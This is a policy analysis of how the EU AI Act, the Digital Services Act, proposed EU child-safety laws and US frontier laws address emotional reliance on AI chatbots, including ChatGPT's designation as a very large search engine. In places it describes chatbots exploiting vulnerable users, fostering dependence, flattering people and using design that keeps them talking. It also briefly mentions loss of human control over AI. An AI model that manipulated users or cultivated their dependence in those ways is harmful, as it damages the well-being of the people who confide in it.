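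The 2025 guidelines give the example of a chatbot that offers mental health support to people with mental disabilities and exploits their limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products or nudge them into harmful behaviour. The analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu suggests that the ban would also cover a therapeutic chatbot that similarly exploited young people's vulnerability.

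In that example the chatbot pushes someone towards a particular harmful act, which emotional reliance usually doesn't involve. A person comes back every evening, enjoys the conversation and gradually sees less of other people. An authority would have to show that the chatbot materially distorted this person's behaviour and that the harm was significant. The research so far would not make that easy. The 981-person trial found a shift in whom people said they would confide in, but no clear loss of human contact in the group that discussed personal matters.

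*Deathly Chatbots under the AI Act*, by Saar, applies the Act to Character.AI, the companion platform in the Garcia lawsuit, and concludes that the platform does not clearly fall under the bans. One of Saar's reasons is that the company did not explicitly design the product to exploit vulnerability. That reason seems weak for Article 5(1)(b), which covers a system's effect as well as its objective. Saar argues more convincingly that a harmful pattern may develop over months and depend on what the user types, so neither the company nor an authority could easily detect it at launch.

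The bans are more useful in severe cases. If a court found that a chatbot had told a vulnerable 16-year-old in the EU that it understood him better than his family did, and that this had contributed to his death, nobody would dispute that the harm was significant. The parties would argue about whether the chatbot had exploited his age and caused the harm.

Legislators have recently shown that they can extend Article 5's list of banned practices. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine. The Digital Omnibus added the ninth, which covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people made without their consent. None of the nine refers to companionship or emotional dependence.

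### Reminders that the chatbot is a machine

Article 50(1) requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The duty covers assistants and companions, whatever their risk tier.

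The guidelines on this duty address emotional attachment. *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations*, a note by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports that the draft suggested periodic reminders for systems to which users may become attached. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, issued in July 2026, kept this suggestion. According to the analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a notice at the start of each conversation may not be enough when users are in distress or at risk of attachment, and providers may need to repeat it.

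The Commission links a duty to how people relate to a chatbot, regardless of what the provider built it for. The duty is slight, however. The provider must remind users that they are talking to a machine, but it need not encourage them to call a friend or check whether long conversations are making them worse off. Saar thinks disclosure might have helped in the Character.AI case, where the family reportedly alleged that the boy did not know he was talking to an AI.

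### When a chatbot is a medical device

A chatbot can also become high-risk through the product route, if it counts as a medical device and needs a third-party assessment. The test again depends on what the maker intends. According to official guidance cited in the analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu, software for assessing, monitoring and managing depression has a medical purpose, but software for "life-style and well-being purposes" does not.

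A product can be a medical device even if its medical purpose is only one of several. A general-purpose assistant could therefore qualify if its provider promoted it as a treatment for depression alongside its other uses. But providers have strong reasons to avoid such claims, and loneliness is not a disease. An assistant that is promoted as offering comfort, companionship or a better mood will probably count as a well-being product rather than a medical device, even if some of its users are seriously depressed. The BioSemi ruling on brain-recording equipment supports this conclusion.

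This route therefore works for chatbots that claim to treat an illness, but it doesn't suit emotional reliance well, because that can develop in people who are healthy when they start using a chatbot.

### Could the Commission add companionship to the list?

The European Commission can add uses to Annex III through a delegated act, which it adopts under existing law without proposing a new one. It presents this power and a yearly review of the list as a way to keep the Act up to date with new risks. Saar proposes a new category for systems designed to interact with users and significantly influence their judgement or emotional state.

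Under Article 7(1), the Commission can add a use to the list only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already there. Companionship does not belong in any of these areas. The Commission might add certain tutoring products under education, but it could hardly add an assistant that a teenager opens at home to talk about a break-up under that heading. The European Parliament and the Council would therefore probably have to amend the Act to include Saar's category.

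When the Commission considers adding a use to the list, Article 7 requires it to take account of how widely people use a system and what harm the system has already caused. Large studies of emotional reliance could therefore influence what goes on the list, as long as the use fits an existing area. They have no such role when a provider classifies its own product.

Listing companion chatbots as high-risk would also impose some duties that suit them badly. Human oversight makes sense for software that ranks job applicants, because a manager can look at the ranking and overrule it. Saar wants the same duty for companion chatbots, but overseeing A's conversations in any detail would require a human to read them. Risk management fits better, because a provider could test how its chatbot behaves over hundreds of messages and correct it before release.

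### Are the existing rules enough?

There is a reasonable case for leaving the high-risk list as it is. Most emotional conversations with chatbots are probably harmless and some are helpful, so strict duties for every system that offers comfort would impose large costs for an uncertain benefit. The bans already cover the worst conduct, including conduct the provider did not intend. The disclosure rule applies to every chatbot that might mislead someone, and developers of the most powerful models must also consider risks to public mental health. *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, notes that the EU has no law specifically on AI companions, but that its rules on online platforms and personal data may also apply.

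This argument applies to a company whose chatbot pressures vulnerable people into serious harm, and to one that sells an untested treatment for depression. For now, it also counts against putting all emotional support in the high-risk tier based on a single month-long trial.

The Act gives much weaker protection against slow harm to someone who is not obviously vulnerable. Beyond a ban that requires significant harm and a notice that a chatbot is a machine, it offers this person very little. It does not require companies to study whether long-term reliance causes such harm. Without that requirement, regulators will have difficulty collecting the evidence that would justify stricter rules or show that they are unnecessary.

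### What the Act does for A, B and C

The Act gives little protection to A, the adult who began with work email. Emotional conversations do not make the assistant high-risk, and the entry on emotion recognition does not cover A's typed messages. A has no vulnerability that Article 5(1)(b) clearly covers, because loneliness is not obviously a "specific social or economic situation". Article 5(1)(a) helps A only if the assistant uses manipulative techniques. The provider must disclose, perhaps repeatedly, that the assistant is an AI, which A has known since the first day.

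B, the 16-year-old, is somewhat better protected. Age is one of the vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b), and the provider must take account of young users when it decides whether it is obvious that the assistant is an AI. If the assistant encouraged B to hide problems from family or to depend on it alone, and serious harm was likely, the ban might apply. If B confides in a polite and supportive assistant every night and drifts away from friends, the Act would treat B much as it treats A.

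In C's case, the companion chatbot's actual use matches the purpose the small firm intended. The chatbot is still not high-risk, because Annex III does not list companionship. The firm's size is irrelevant. Legislators could add companionship to the list without giving up application-based tiering.

The same fix might even cover A. If legislators added emotional support to Annex III and paragraph 12 remained, a provider that sold its assistant as suitable for almost anything would be taken to intend emotional support as well. It could avoid the high-risk tier only by clearly excluding that use in all its materials. OpenAI already cautions against emotional reliance on ChatGPT, so it might well try this. Authorities would then have to decide whether a company can exclude emotional support in its materials while its assistant keeps providing it.

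## Training compute as a trigger for duties on AI models

The AI Act's high-risk list applies to finished systems and depends on the purpose their providers intend. The Act has separate rules for the models inside those systems, and intended purpose hardly matters under these rules. The strictest duties depend mainly on how much computation a company used to train its model, so a provider cannot avoid them by changing how it markets the model.

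The European Commission's first draft of the Act, from April 2021, had no such rules. National governments began discussing general-purpose AI later that year, but ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the problem urgent. Millions of people were using a product with no single purpose, and other companies were building products on the model behind it. A firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model cannot document training data it has never seen. In December 2023, the European Parliament and the Council agreed to put duties on the companies that train the models.

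According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models must inform the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must do considerably more. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, sent its first formal questions three weeks later. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office prefers informal talks and uses its formal powers when those fail.

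### How a model comes to pose "systemic risk"

The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as amended in July 2026, lists two ways a model can qualify for this tier. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. It is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. A model also qualifies if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

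The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies budget for computation long before training begins, so notification can come well before anyone uses the model. The provider may contest the classification by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, but under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), it cannot rely on its safeguards to do so.

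When the Commission considers designating a model itself, it must weigh the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a copy of the text, lists seven:

- the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside a model
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used for training
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on benchmarks, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
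- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users have access
- the number of registered end-users

The Act's tier is based mostly on capability, but the criteria of business reach and end-user numbers measure how widely a model is used. In principle, the Commission could designate a model with modest capabilities because a huge number of people use it.

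Emotional reliance on a general-purpose model may not be enough for the European Commission to designate it as posing systemic risk under the EU AI Act. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models, and people can rely emotionally on a simple model. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is broader. It refers to high-impact capabilities or a significant market impact due to reach, which suggests that reach alone might be enough.

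In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research service, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) defend the use of reach. Their main concern is bias. A slight political slant may have little effect in one conversation but could shift public opinion across millions, even if the model is not especially capable. They think such harms are less severe than the catastrophes people fear from frontier models, but almost certainly happening already. The same reasoning extends fairly naturally to reliance.

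Röttger and colleagues propose that companies report each model's number of monthly users and that the regulator add up the totals. They assume that nobody will know what the conversations are about. This protects privacy, but someone who asks for recipes would count the same as someone who confides in an assistant every night. The Commission seems to be in no hurry to work on the criteria for systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note gave priority to reviewing the compute threshold and ranked those criteria lower.

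### Which models cross the threshold

The Commission's guidelines include a rule of thumb for estimating training compute:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to adjust the parameters afterwards, for a total of about six.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations, so the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on the same data takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, about one-fourteenth of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the developer would have to train the smaller model on about 208 trillion tokens or train a model with about 111 billion parameters on the original data.

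The smaller model still counts as general-purpose, because the Commission normally uses a threshold of 10^23 operations for models that generate language. Its provider therefore has the basic duties on copyright and training data but does not have to assess systemic risks. A companion chatbot could run on this model, since remembering a user's day and replying warmly do not require dangerous capabilities such as designing a virus.

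### Firms that adapt another company's model

Most companion firms don't train a model from scratch. They fine-tune an existing one, which means training it a little further on their own examples, or they write instructions for it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

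For the 8-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is 2.4 × 10^23 operations. A firm that fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of romantic dialogue would use about 4.8 × 10^19 operations by the same rule of thumb, or one five-thousandth of the amount that would make it a provider. That much fine-tuning may still be enough to make a neutral assistant respond like a devoted romantic partner.

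The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test, and it has a decent reason for setting the threshold high. Thousands of small businesses adapt models for harmless purposes, and imposing full duties on all of them would achieve little. But the amount of computation is a much worse guide to a change in a model's personality than to a gain in its general ability. The firm remains responsible for its finished chatbot under the Act's rules on systems, though those rules have the gaps already described for companionship.

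If a firm builds a companion app on a model above the training compute threshold, the model's original provider keeps its duties for that model. Two companion apps that feel identical to users could therefore use models whose providers have very different legal duties.

### What the Code of Practice asks providers to assess

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission endorsed in 2025. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it must show that it meets these duties in some other way.

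The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; help with cyberattacks; and "harmful manipulation". The last, which sounds closest to emotional reliance, concerns the strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The Code especially emphasises influence that builds up over several turns of conversation and that people cannot reasonably detect.

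This would cover a model that covertly influenced how millions of people voted. It fits A's situation poorly, because A's assistant has no evident strategy and makes no attempt to change A's beliefs, and a person can become dependent on a chatbot without any attempt at persuasion.

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. Röttger and colleagues found that the Code's third draft explicitly made risks from wide use a secondary consideration. They thought most of the duties were general enough to cover such risks if a provider chose to include them.

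### Do these duties reach public mental health?

*EU's Role in Teen AI Safety* (Besliu, 2025) quotes Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the Act, as saying that the most successful chatbots, such as ChatGPT, fall under the systemic-risk rules. He says their providers must therefore assess and reduce risks to public mental health.

The claim has a sound legal basis. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions foreseeable harm to public health, and according to the analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the risks to assess under the Code "may include" public mental health. Providers must also report serious harm to someone's mental health if they have reasonable grounds to suspect the model contributed to it, directly or indirectly.

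However, "may include" is weaker than Benifei's wording. Public mental health is not one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, so a provider has to assess it only after identifying it as a systemic risk. The provider could decide that reliance does not depend on frontier capabilities, or that the evidence of harm is too weak. The month-long trial with 981 people, which found no significant average rise in dependence, would support the second argument. Reporting duties apply to a suicide or a breakdown, but are unlikely to apply when a person gradually sees friends less often.

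Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the Parliament whom Besliu also interviewed, doubts that the testing rules go far enough and compares them unfavourably with those for toys and medical devices. Benifei is right that a provider that ignored mental health would be taking a legal risk. But the Act largely lets the provider decide whether to study the slow kind of harm, and the AI Office would have to press providers to do so. The August questionnaires went to providers of these models, so the office can at least ask them about it.

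### Catastrophe laws in California and New York

Two American states also use training compute as a trigger, but with a higher threshold and a much narrower definition of harm. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

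| Law | Training compute | Further condition | Harm the main duties address |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | None, but the provider can contest the presumption | Large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
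| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $100 million spent on training compute | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |

The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example is above the EU threshold but would need almost three times as much training compute to reach the American one. The companies behind the leading assistants probably meet both thresholds. California requires them to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents.

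Even if the law covers the company, it does not help A, because neither state's definition of a catastrophe includes emotional reliance. California law requires a single incident in which a model helps to make weapons of mass destruction, escapes control or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or commits something like murder or theft. If a chatbot left 100,000 people somewhat more isolated, there would be no incident to report. The deaths alleged in the lawsuits against OpenAI would not count as one catastrophe either, because they are separate events.

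New York's original text did not require a single incident, so harm to different people could in theory have been added together. But it too required either a weapon of mass destruction or conduct that would be a crime if a human had committed it, so it would not have covered harm from keeping someone company every night alone.

*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) explains why harms of this kind are hard to describe in such terms. They build up over weeks or months, there may be nothing wrong with any single reply, and the person may welcome the change while it happens. Some of the harm also falls on friends and relatives who never used the chatbot. A definition that counts casualties after an event leaves all of this out.

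The narrow definition in the two laws may be reasonable, because it gives companies a clear duty and keeps rare but enormous dangers from being overlooked among hundreds of lesser ones. California passed a separate law on companion chatbots the same autumn. But a company that has published a catastrophe plan has not necessarily examined how its assistant affects people who confide in it.

### Is compute a good measure of capability?

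Heim sees practical advantages in using training compute as a first filter. Compute is also hard to manipulate through wording, because the number of operations does not depend on how a provider describes its model. By contrast, paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines on high-risk systems has led to long arguments over what a provider "intends". The Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%, and the 400-billion-parameter model would be covered even if its provider had overestimated its compute by that much.

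The link between compute and ability weakens over time, though, because better training methods produce equally capable models with fewer operations. Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The Commission's guidelines let them leave out the computation used to train the large model, so the small model can gain much of its skill without falling into the same legal category. New York's original text addressed this by covering some models distilled from frontier models if the computation cost more than $5 million.

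The threshold may now also cover too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted an update, because the figure dated from 2023 and tens of models would soon exceed it. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the figure when necessary, but the July 2026 text still has 10^25. Raising it would make sense if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, but it would also exempt the providers of some popular models from the only EU duty that might lead them to study mental health.

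Compute may still be useful for its original purpose despite these objections. A model that can help design a weapon will probably take a great deal of computation to train, at least when such models first appear. Compute is much less closely connected to emotional reliance, which depends more on warmth, memory and constant availability than on raw ability, so a better estimate of capability would not solve that problem.

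### Testing for persuasion instead

Regulators could test what a model can do and attach duties to the result. The Act already allows this in part, since Article 51 refers to "indicators and benchmarks" and the Commission may add new ones. Persuasion is an obvious capability to test. Researchers could compare how much opinions or donations change among people who talk to the model and people who talk to nobody, and regulators could apply extra duties to models above a set score.

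Such a test would probably find an effect, because it is well established that conversations with current models can change people's opinions. But a change of opinion does not show reliance, since a chatbot may persuade someone who has no wish to talk to it again.

Ifländer and colleagues cite research in which people became surer that they were right and less willing to settle conflicts with others after talking to chatbots that flattered and agreed with them. A persuasion test could miss this effect, because such a chatbot mostly confirms what people already think. People may also resist an occasional argument but have little reason to resist a sympathetic listener.

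A persuasion score could therefore mislead a regulator by rating a model high because it debates brilliantly, even if nobody wants to confide in it, and rating a mild, agreeable companion low. Ifländer and colleagues call instead for tests over many turns of conversation and for measures of dependency, though they acknowledge that good ones do not yet exist. Such tests would suit the problem better but would be slow, because a company can count operations before training ends but must wait weeks or months to see whether people become dependent.

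### What compute thresholds do for A, B and C

If Benifei is right about ChatGPT and its rivals, A's assistant almost certainly runs on a model above the EU threshold. This improves on the high-risk list because the provider has duties however A uses the assistant. The provider should at least consider whether having millions of users in A's situation poses a risk to public mental health, but if it decides that it does not, nothing changes for A. In California and New York, the same company must plan for catastrophes, but A's isolation does not count as one.

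B, the 16-year-old, is in almost the same position, since a compute threshold does not depend on a user's age. The provider could treat teenagers as a group at greater risk in its assessment, but the threshold does not require it to. If B suffered serious psychological harm and the provider had reason to suspect its model, it would have to report the incident to the AI Office, and the report might help other teenagers later.

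For C, whether any company must assess systemic risk depends on how much computation went into training the model the small firm chose. If the companion runs on the 8-billion-parameter model, nobody has to assess systemic risk unless the Commission designates that model. If the firm rents a frontier model, the company that trained the model must assess its systemic risks, but may know little about the personality the firm has given the companion. The firm itself stays outside the systemic-risk rules either way, because its fine-tuning uses far too little computation to count.

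## ChatGPT's designation under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on online services that already have a great many users, whereas a compute threshold can apply to a model before anyone uses it. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", making it the first AI chatbot in the law's top tier. OpenAI will have to assess how the service affects minors and users' mental well-being, regardless of ChatGPT's stated purpose. But the designation rests on ChatGPT's ability to search the web, and people who confide in a chatbot are usually not searching for anything.

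### How ChatGPT crossed the threshold

The top tier starts at 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. Search engine providers must publish their user numbers at least every six months, and Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission relies on these figures. OpenAI reported 120.4 million ChatGPT search users for the six months to September 2025 and 159.1 million for the six months to March 2026. The latest figure, in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is 185.6 million, more than four times the threshold. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), only two search engines were already in the tier: Google Search, with 364 million users, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million.

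The Commission still took about ten months to decide, because user numbers matter only if the service is an online platform or an online search engine. Both are "intermediary services" under the DSA, a term that broadly means businesses that transmit, store or help people find information that others supply.

ChatGPT is neither clearly an online platform nor clearly a search engine. An online platform, such as a social network, stores information at a user's request and spreads it to the public, whereas most conversations with ChatGPT are private. A search engine lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format", according to the definition quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. ChatGPT can do that, but it can also write an answer without consulting any websites.

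### The "hybrid service" and its critics

The Commission's public reasoning is brief. Its press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and concludes from this that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) had made a fuller argument for this result six months earlier in *Between search and platform*. They read the definition by function, so it makes little difference whether a person who asks a question receives information from across the web as ten links or as a paragraph. Google and Bing now show AI-written summaries too. Their best legal evidence is Recital 119 of the AI Act, which says that a chatbot may provide a search engine when it searches websites and combines the results in a single answer.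 Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) adds that the Commission had already taken a "functional approach" to another DSA definition when it fined the social network X in December 2025.

Lorente and Gardhouse go further, arguing that ChatGPT works as a search engine even without web access because training has compressed much of the internet into the model. This argument is much less convincing, because a model that draws on its training is not searching any website. On this reading, nearly every chatbot that answers factual questions would be a search engine. Even then, a message such as "I had a horrible day" is not really a search query.

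The main objection to the designation is that ChatGPT writes most of its output itself. The law assumes that an intermediary stays essentially neutral towards content other people produce, as Marco Bassini, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, points out in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*. He accepts that the phrase "in any format" gives the Commission a reasonable answer, at least for summaries of web pages.

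The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform instead. Lorente and Gardhouse think that label partly fits, because paying users can publish customised versions of the chatbot for others to find and use. But platforms are generally not liable for what their users post (a protection called "safe harbour"). The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that the platform label would have implied that ChatGPT's replies are someone else's content. That would be strange, since OpenAI's own model generates them, so the search engine label was probably the better choice, though it also fits poorly.

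### What OpenAI must do from January 2027

OpenAI's most important duty is to assess systemic risks every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must cover risks from the design and functioning of the service, from related systems and from how people use the service. OpenAI must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks it finds.

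The types of risk listed in the DSA include negative effects on minors and serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. This is stronger than the AI Act's rules on powerful models, which let a provider largely decide for itself whether to include public mental health in its assessment. But because the DSA refers to "serious" consequences, OpenAI could still cite the 981-person trial's weak findings on dependence to argue that the risk to adults is minor.

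The DSA doesn't prescribe particular remedies for emotional reliance. Bassini suggests that the Commission could require emergency mechanisms for users in immediate danger. These would do little for someone who gradually stops seeing friends. Changes to the product's design would be more relevant, and the Commission has begun to use the DSA to address design, issuing preliminary findings against Meta in July 2026 over addictive features on Instagram and Facebook. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be ending every reply with a question that invites another message.

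Advertising makes such design choices more important. OpenAI began showing adverts to some European users of ChatGPT in August 2026, which gives it a reason to keep people talking. Vermeulen and Lemoine note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that OpenAI must include its advertising system in the risk assessment and publish a searchable record of the adverts it runs.

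OpenAI must also pay for an independent audit every year, set up a compliance team separate from its operations, and give regulators the data they need to check that it complies. Fines can reach 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Researchers may gain the most from the designation. Once regulators have vetted them, they can request internal data to study systemic risks and judge whether OpenAI's countermeasures work. With records covering a year or more, they could begin to test whether people who turn to ChatGPT for comfort come to depend on it, which the month-long trial was too short to settle. They would still need surveys to learn whether those people had lost touch with friends. A separate right to publicly accessible data is much less useful because the relevant conversations are private.

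Researchers' access to data may be slow. Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and the applicants withdrew six of them, according to PPC Land. Chat logs are also far more intimate than most platform data, so OpenAI will have good grounds to insist on strict safeguards.

None of these extra duties applies yet. The Commission gave OpenAI four months from notification to comply, and describes the deadline as January 2027. OpenAI told PYMNTS that it was preparing to comply (*ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*), and has since published the higher user figure. Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando challenged their own designations in court, but OpenAI accepted in its statement that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA".

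Enforcement will probably take much longer. The shopping platform Temu received its designation in May 2024 and its first fine two years later, for a poor risk assessment. At the same pace, a fine for OpenAI would come in the second half of 2028.

### Do the duties cover conversation or only search?

OpenAI's statement referred to "ChatGPT search", and its published figures count only people who use the search features, but the Commission's decision names ChatGPT as a whole. The difference matters a great deal for emotional reliance, because most emotional conversations presumably don't involve web search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT uses web search for 46% of queries.

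The Commission's treatment of WhatsApp and Snapchat gives good reason to expect a narrow reading, since in both cases it named a whole product but regulated only the part that met the definition. It designated WhatsApp because of Channels, its public broadcasting feature, and Digital Watch's *EU moves closer to decision on ChatGPT oversight* notes that the rules applied only to those public channels. Snapchat's designation likewise concerned its social network and not its messaging service, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine.

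Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, fears the same outcome for ChatGPT. According to The Next Web, she thinks risks from the chatbot itself, including emotional dependency, fall outside the law's strongest duties. In the article's example, a request for the names of local candidates should be covered, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not be.

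The comparison with WhatsApp has a weakness, however. WhatsApp separates private messages from posts on public channels, and a user always knows which one is on the screen. In ChatGPT, the same model writes every reply and determines when to search. Suppose a user asks why people wake at three in the morning. ChatGPT finds some articles, summarises them and adds a question about whether something is on the user's mind. The next forty messages involve no search. On the narrow reading, OpenAI would have to assess the first reply but could ignore the rest.

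Vermeulen and Lemoine therefore suggest that the chat function could count as a "related system", which the risk assessment must cover. The Commission also said in its press release that the designation gives it power to investigate "any related system". In October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, the Commission said that large AI models could come under the DSA if they formed part of a service it had already designated. It has since opened an investigation into X that includes Grok, its built-in chatbot. This suggests that the Commission is willing to look beyond the feature that justified a designation, although the parallel is imperfect because X is a public network and ChatGPT is mostly private.

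The duties certainly cover search. The Commission can probably also ask OpenAI about the chat function, especially where it overlaps with search. It is much less clear whether OpenAI must assess emotional conversations that involve no search. The full decision was not yet public in the week of the designation, and the EU's courts may have to settle the question even once it is. OpenAI's first risk assessment will show how the company interprets its duties.

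### Strengths and limits of counting users

A user count is an attractive trigger because a regulator can compare it with a fixed threshold and a provider cannot lower it by rewriting its marketing. It also places costly duties on companies that can afford them. Verfassungsblog cites an estimate of €260 million a year for a single large platform, which would put most small firms out of business. A design flaw that harms one user in 10,000 also matters far more in a service with 185 million users, where it harms 18,500 people, than in one with 50,000, where it harms five.

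The DSA counts people who submit a query and see "indexed" information in response, a definition written with ordinary search engines in mind. OpenAI counts only users of ChatGPT's search features, while Lorente and Gardhouse would count everyone who uses ChatGPT, since any prompt may lead to a search. ChatGPT is so far above the threshold that the choice makes no difference, but it could determine whether a smaller chatbot is designated, or a service like the gaming platform Roblox, which entered the tier with 46.6 million users.

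The larger problem is that the number doesn't measure how people use the service. The reported figure would be the same whether one in 100 of ChatGPT's search users relied on it emotionally (about 1.9 million people) or one in 10,000 did (about 19,000).

A crude trigger can work well if it only has to identify services worth examining and the risk assessment must then cover how people use them. But this fails if the assessment covers only ChatGPT's search feature, so the dispute over scope matters more than the accuracy of the user count.

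A user threshold also takes effect late. By January 2027, ChatGPT will have been available for more than four years and its search feature for more than two, so tens of millions of Europeans will already have formed habits in how they use it.

Lowering the user threshold would bring in smaller services, and China's rules on human-like AI have their own user thresholds. In the EU, though, a lower threshold would not be enough, because a companion app that keeps conversations private and never searches the web might be neither a platform nor a search engine, even with 50 million users. If its users could publish characters for others to talk to, it might count as a platform under the argument Lorente and Gardhouse make about customised versions of ChatGPT.

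### ChatGPT users and everyone else

If A lives in the EU and the assistant is ChatGPT, the designation may eventually help A. OpenAI would have to consider whether nightly reliance seriously harms users' well-being, and researchers could check its answer. This depends on the broad reading of the decision, because A's conversations are mostly about A's own life. If A had chosen an assistant the Commission has not designated, these duties would not apply, although the harm would be the same.

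B, the 16-year-old, has a somewhat stronger position. The law lists negative effects on minors as a separate risk and does not require those effects to be "serious". B also uses ChatGPT for schoolwork, which often involves looking things up, so more of B's conversations begin with a search. An assessment that followed those conversations to the end would show B moving from homework to confiding in ChatGPT.

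C does not benefit from the designation, because the small firm's companion chatbot has far fewer than 45 million users. The firm therefore has no duty under the DSA to assess systemic risks, however many hours C spends with the chatbot. National authorities supervise smaller online services that count as intermediaries, but a private companion chatbot may not be one.

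## The proposed EU KIDS Act and Digital Fairness Act

In autumn 2026 the European Commission proposed two laws that would apply to chatbots whether or not they search the web or have millions of users. The KIDS Act of 17 September would protect minors, and it explicitly mentions emotional dependence on chatbots. The Digital Fairness Act of 11 November would protect consumers of all ages from manipulative and addictive design. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the term "addictive design" had never before appeared in the operative articles of an EU legislative text. The European Parliament and the Council can still change both proposals.

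### Why chatbots have no minimum age

Press coverage of the KIDS Act has concentrated on the age of 15, below which children could not open their own accounts on social networks and video-sharing platforms. Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, calls this a very small part of a draft with more than 40 articles. Children under 13 could generally have no account, and those aged 13 and 14 could have only a limited "mini account" that a parent or guardian sets up and supervises, according to Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*

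The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* sets an age limit only for social networks and video platforms and gives chatbots design rules instead, though chatbots came close to having an age limit too. Members of the European Parliament had called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents agree, according to the European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. In July 2026, an expert report for the Commission said that children under 13 should not use companions unsupervised, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026). Days before the proposal's launch, TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids* described a draft that would have restricted chatbots for everyone under 15.

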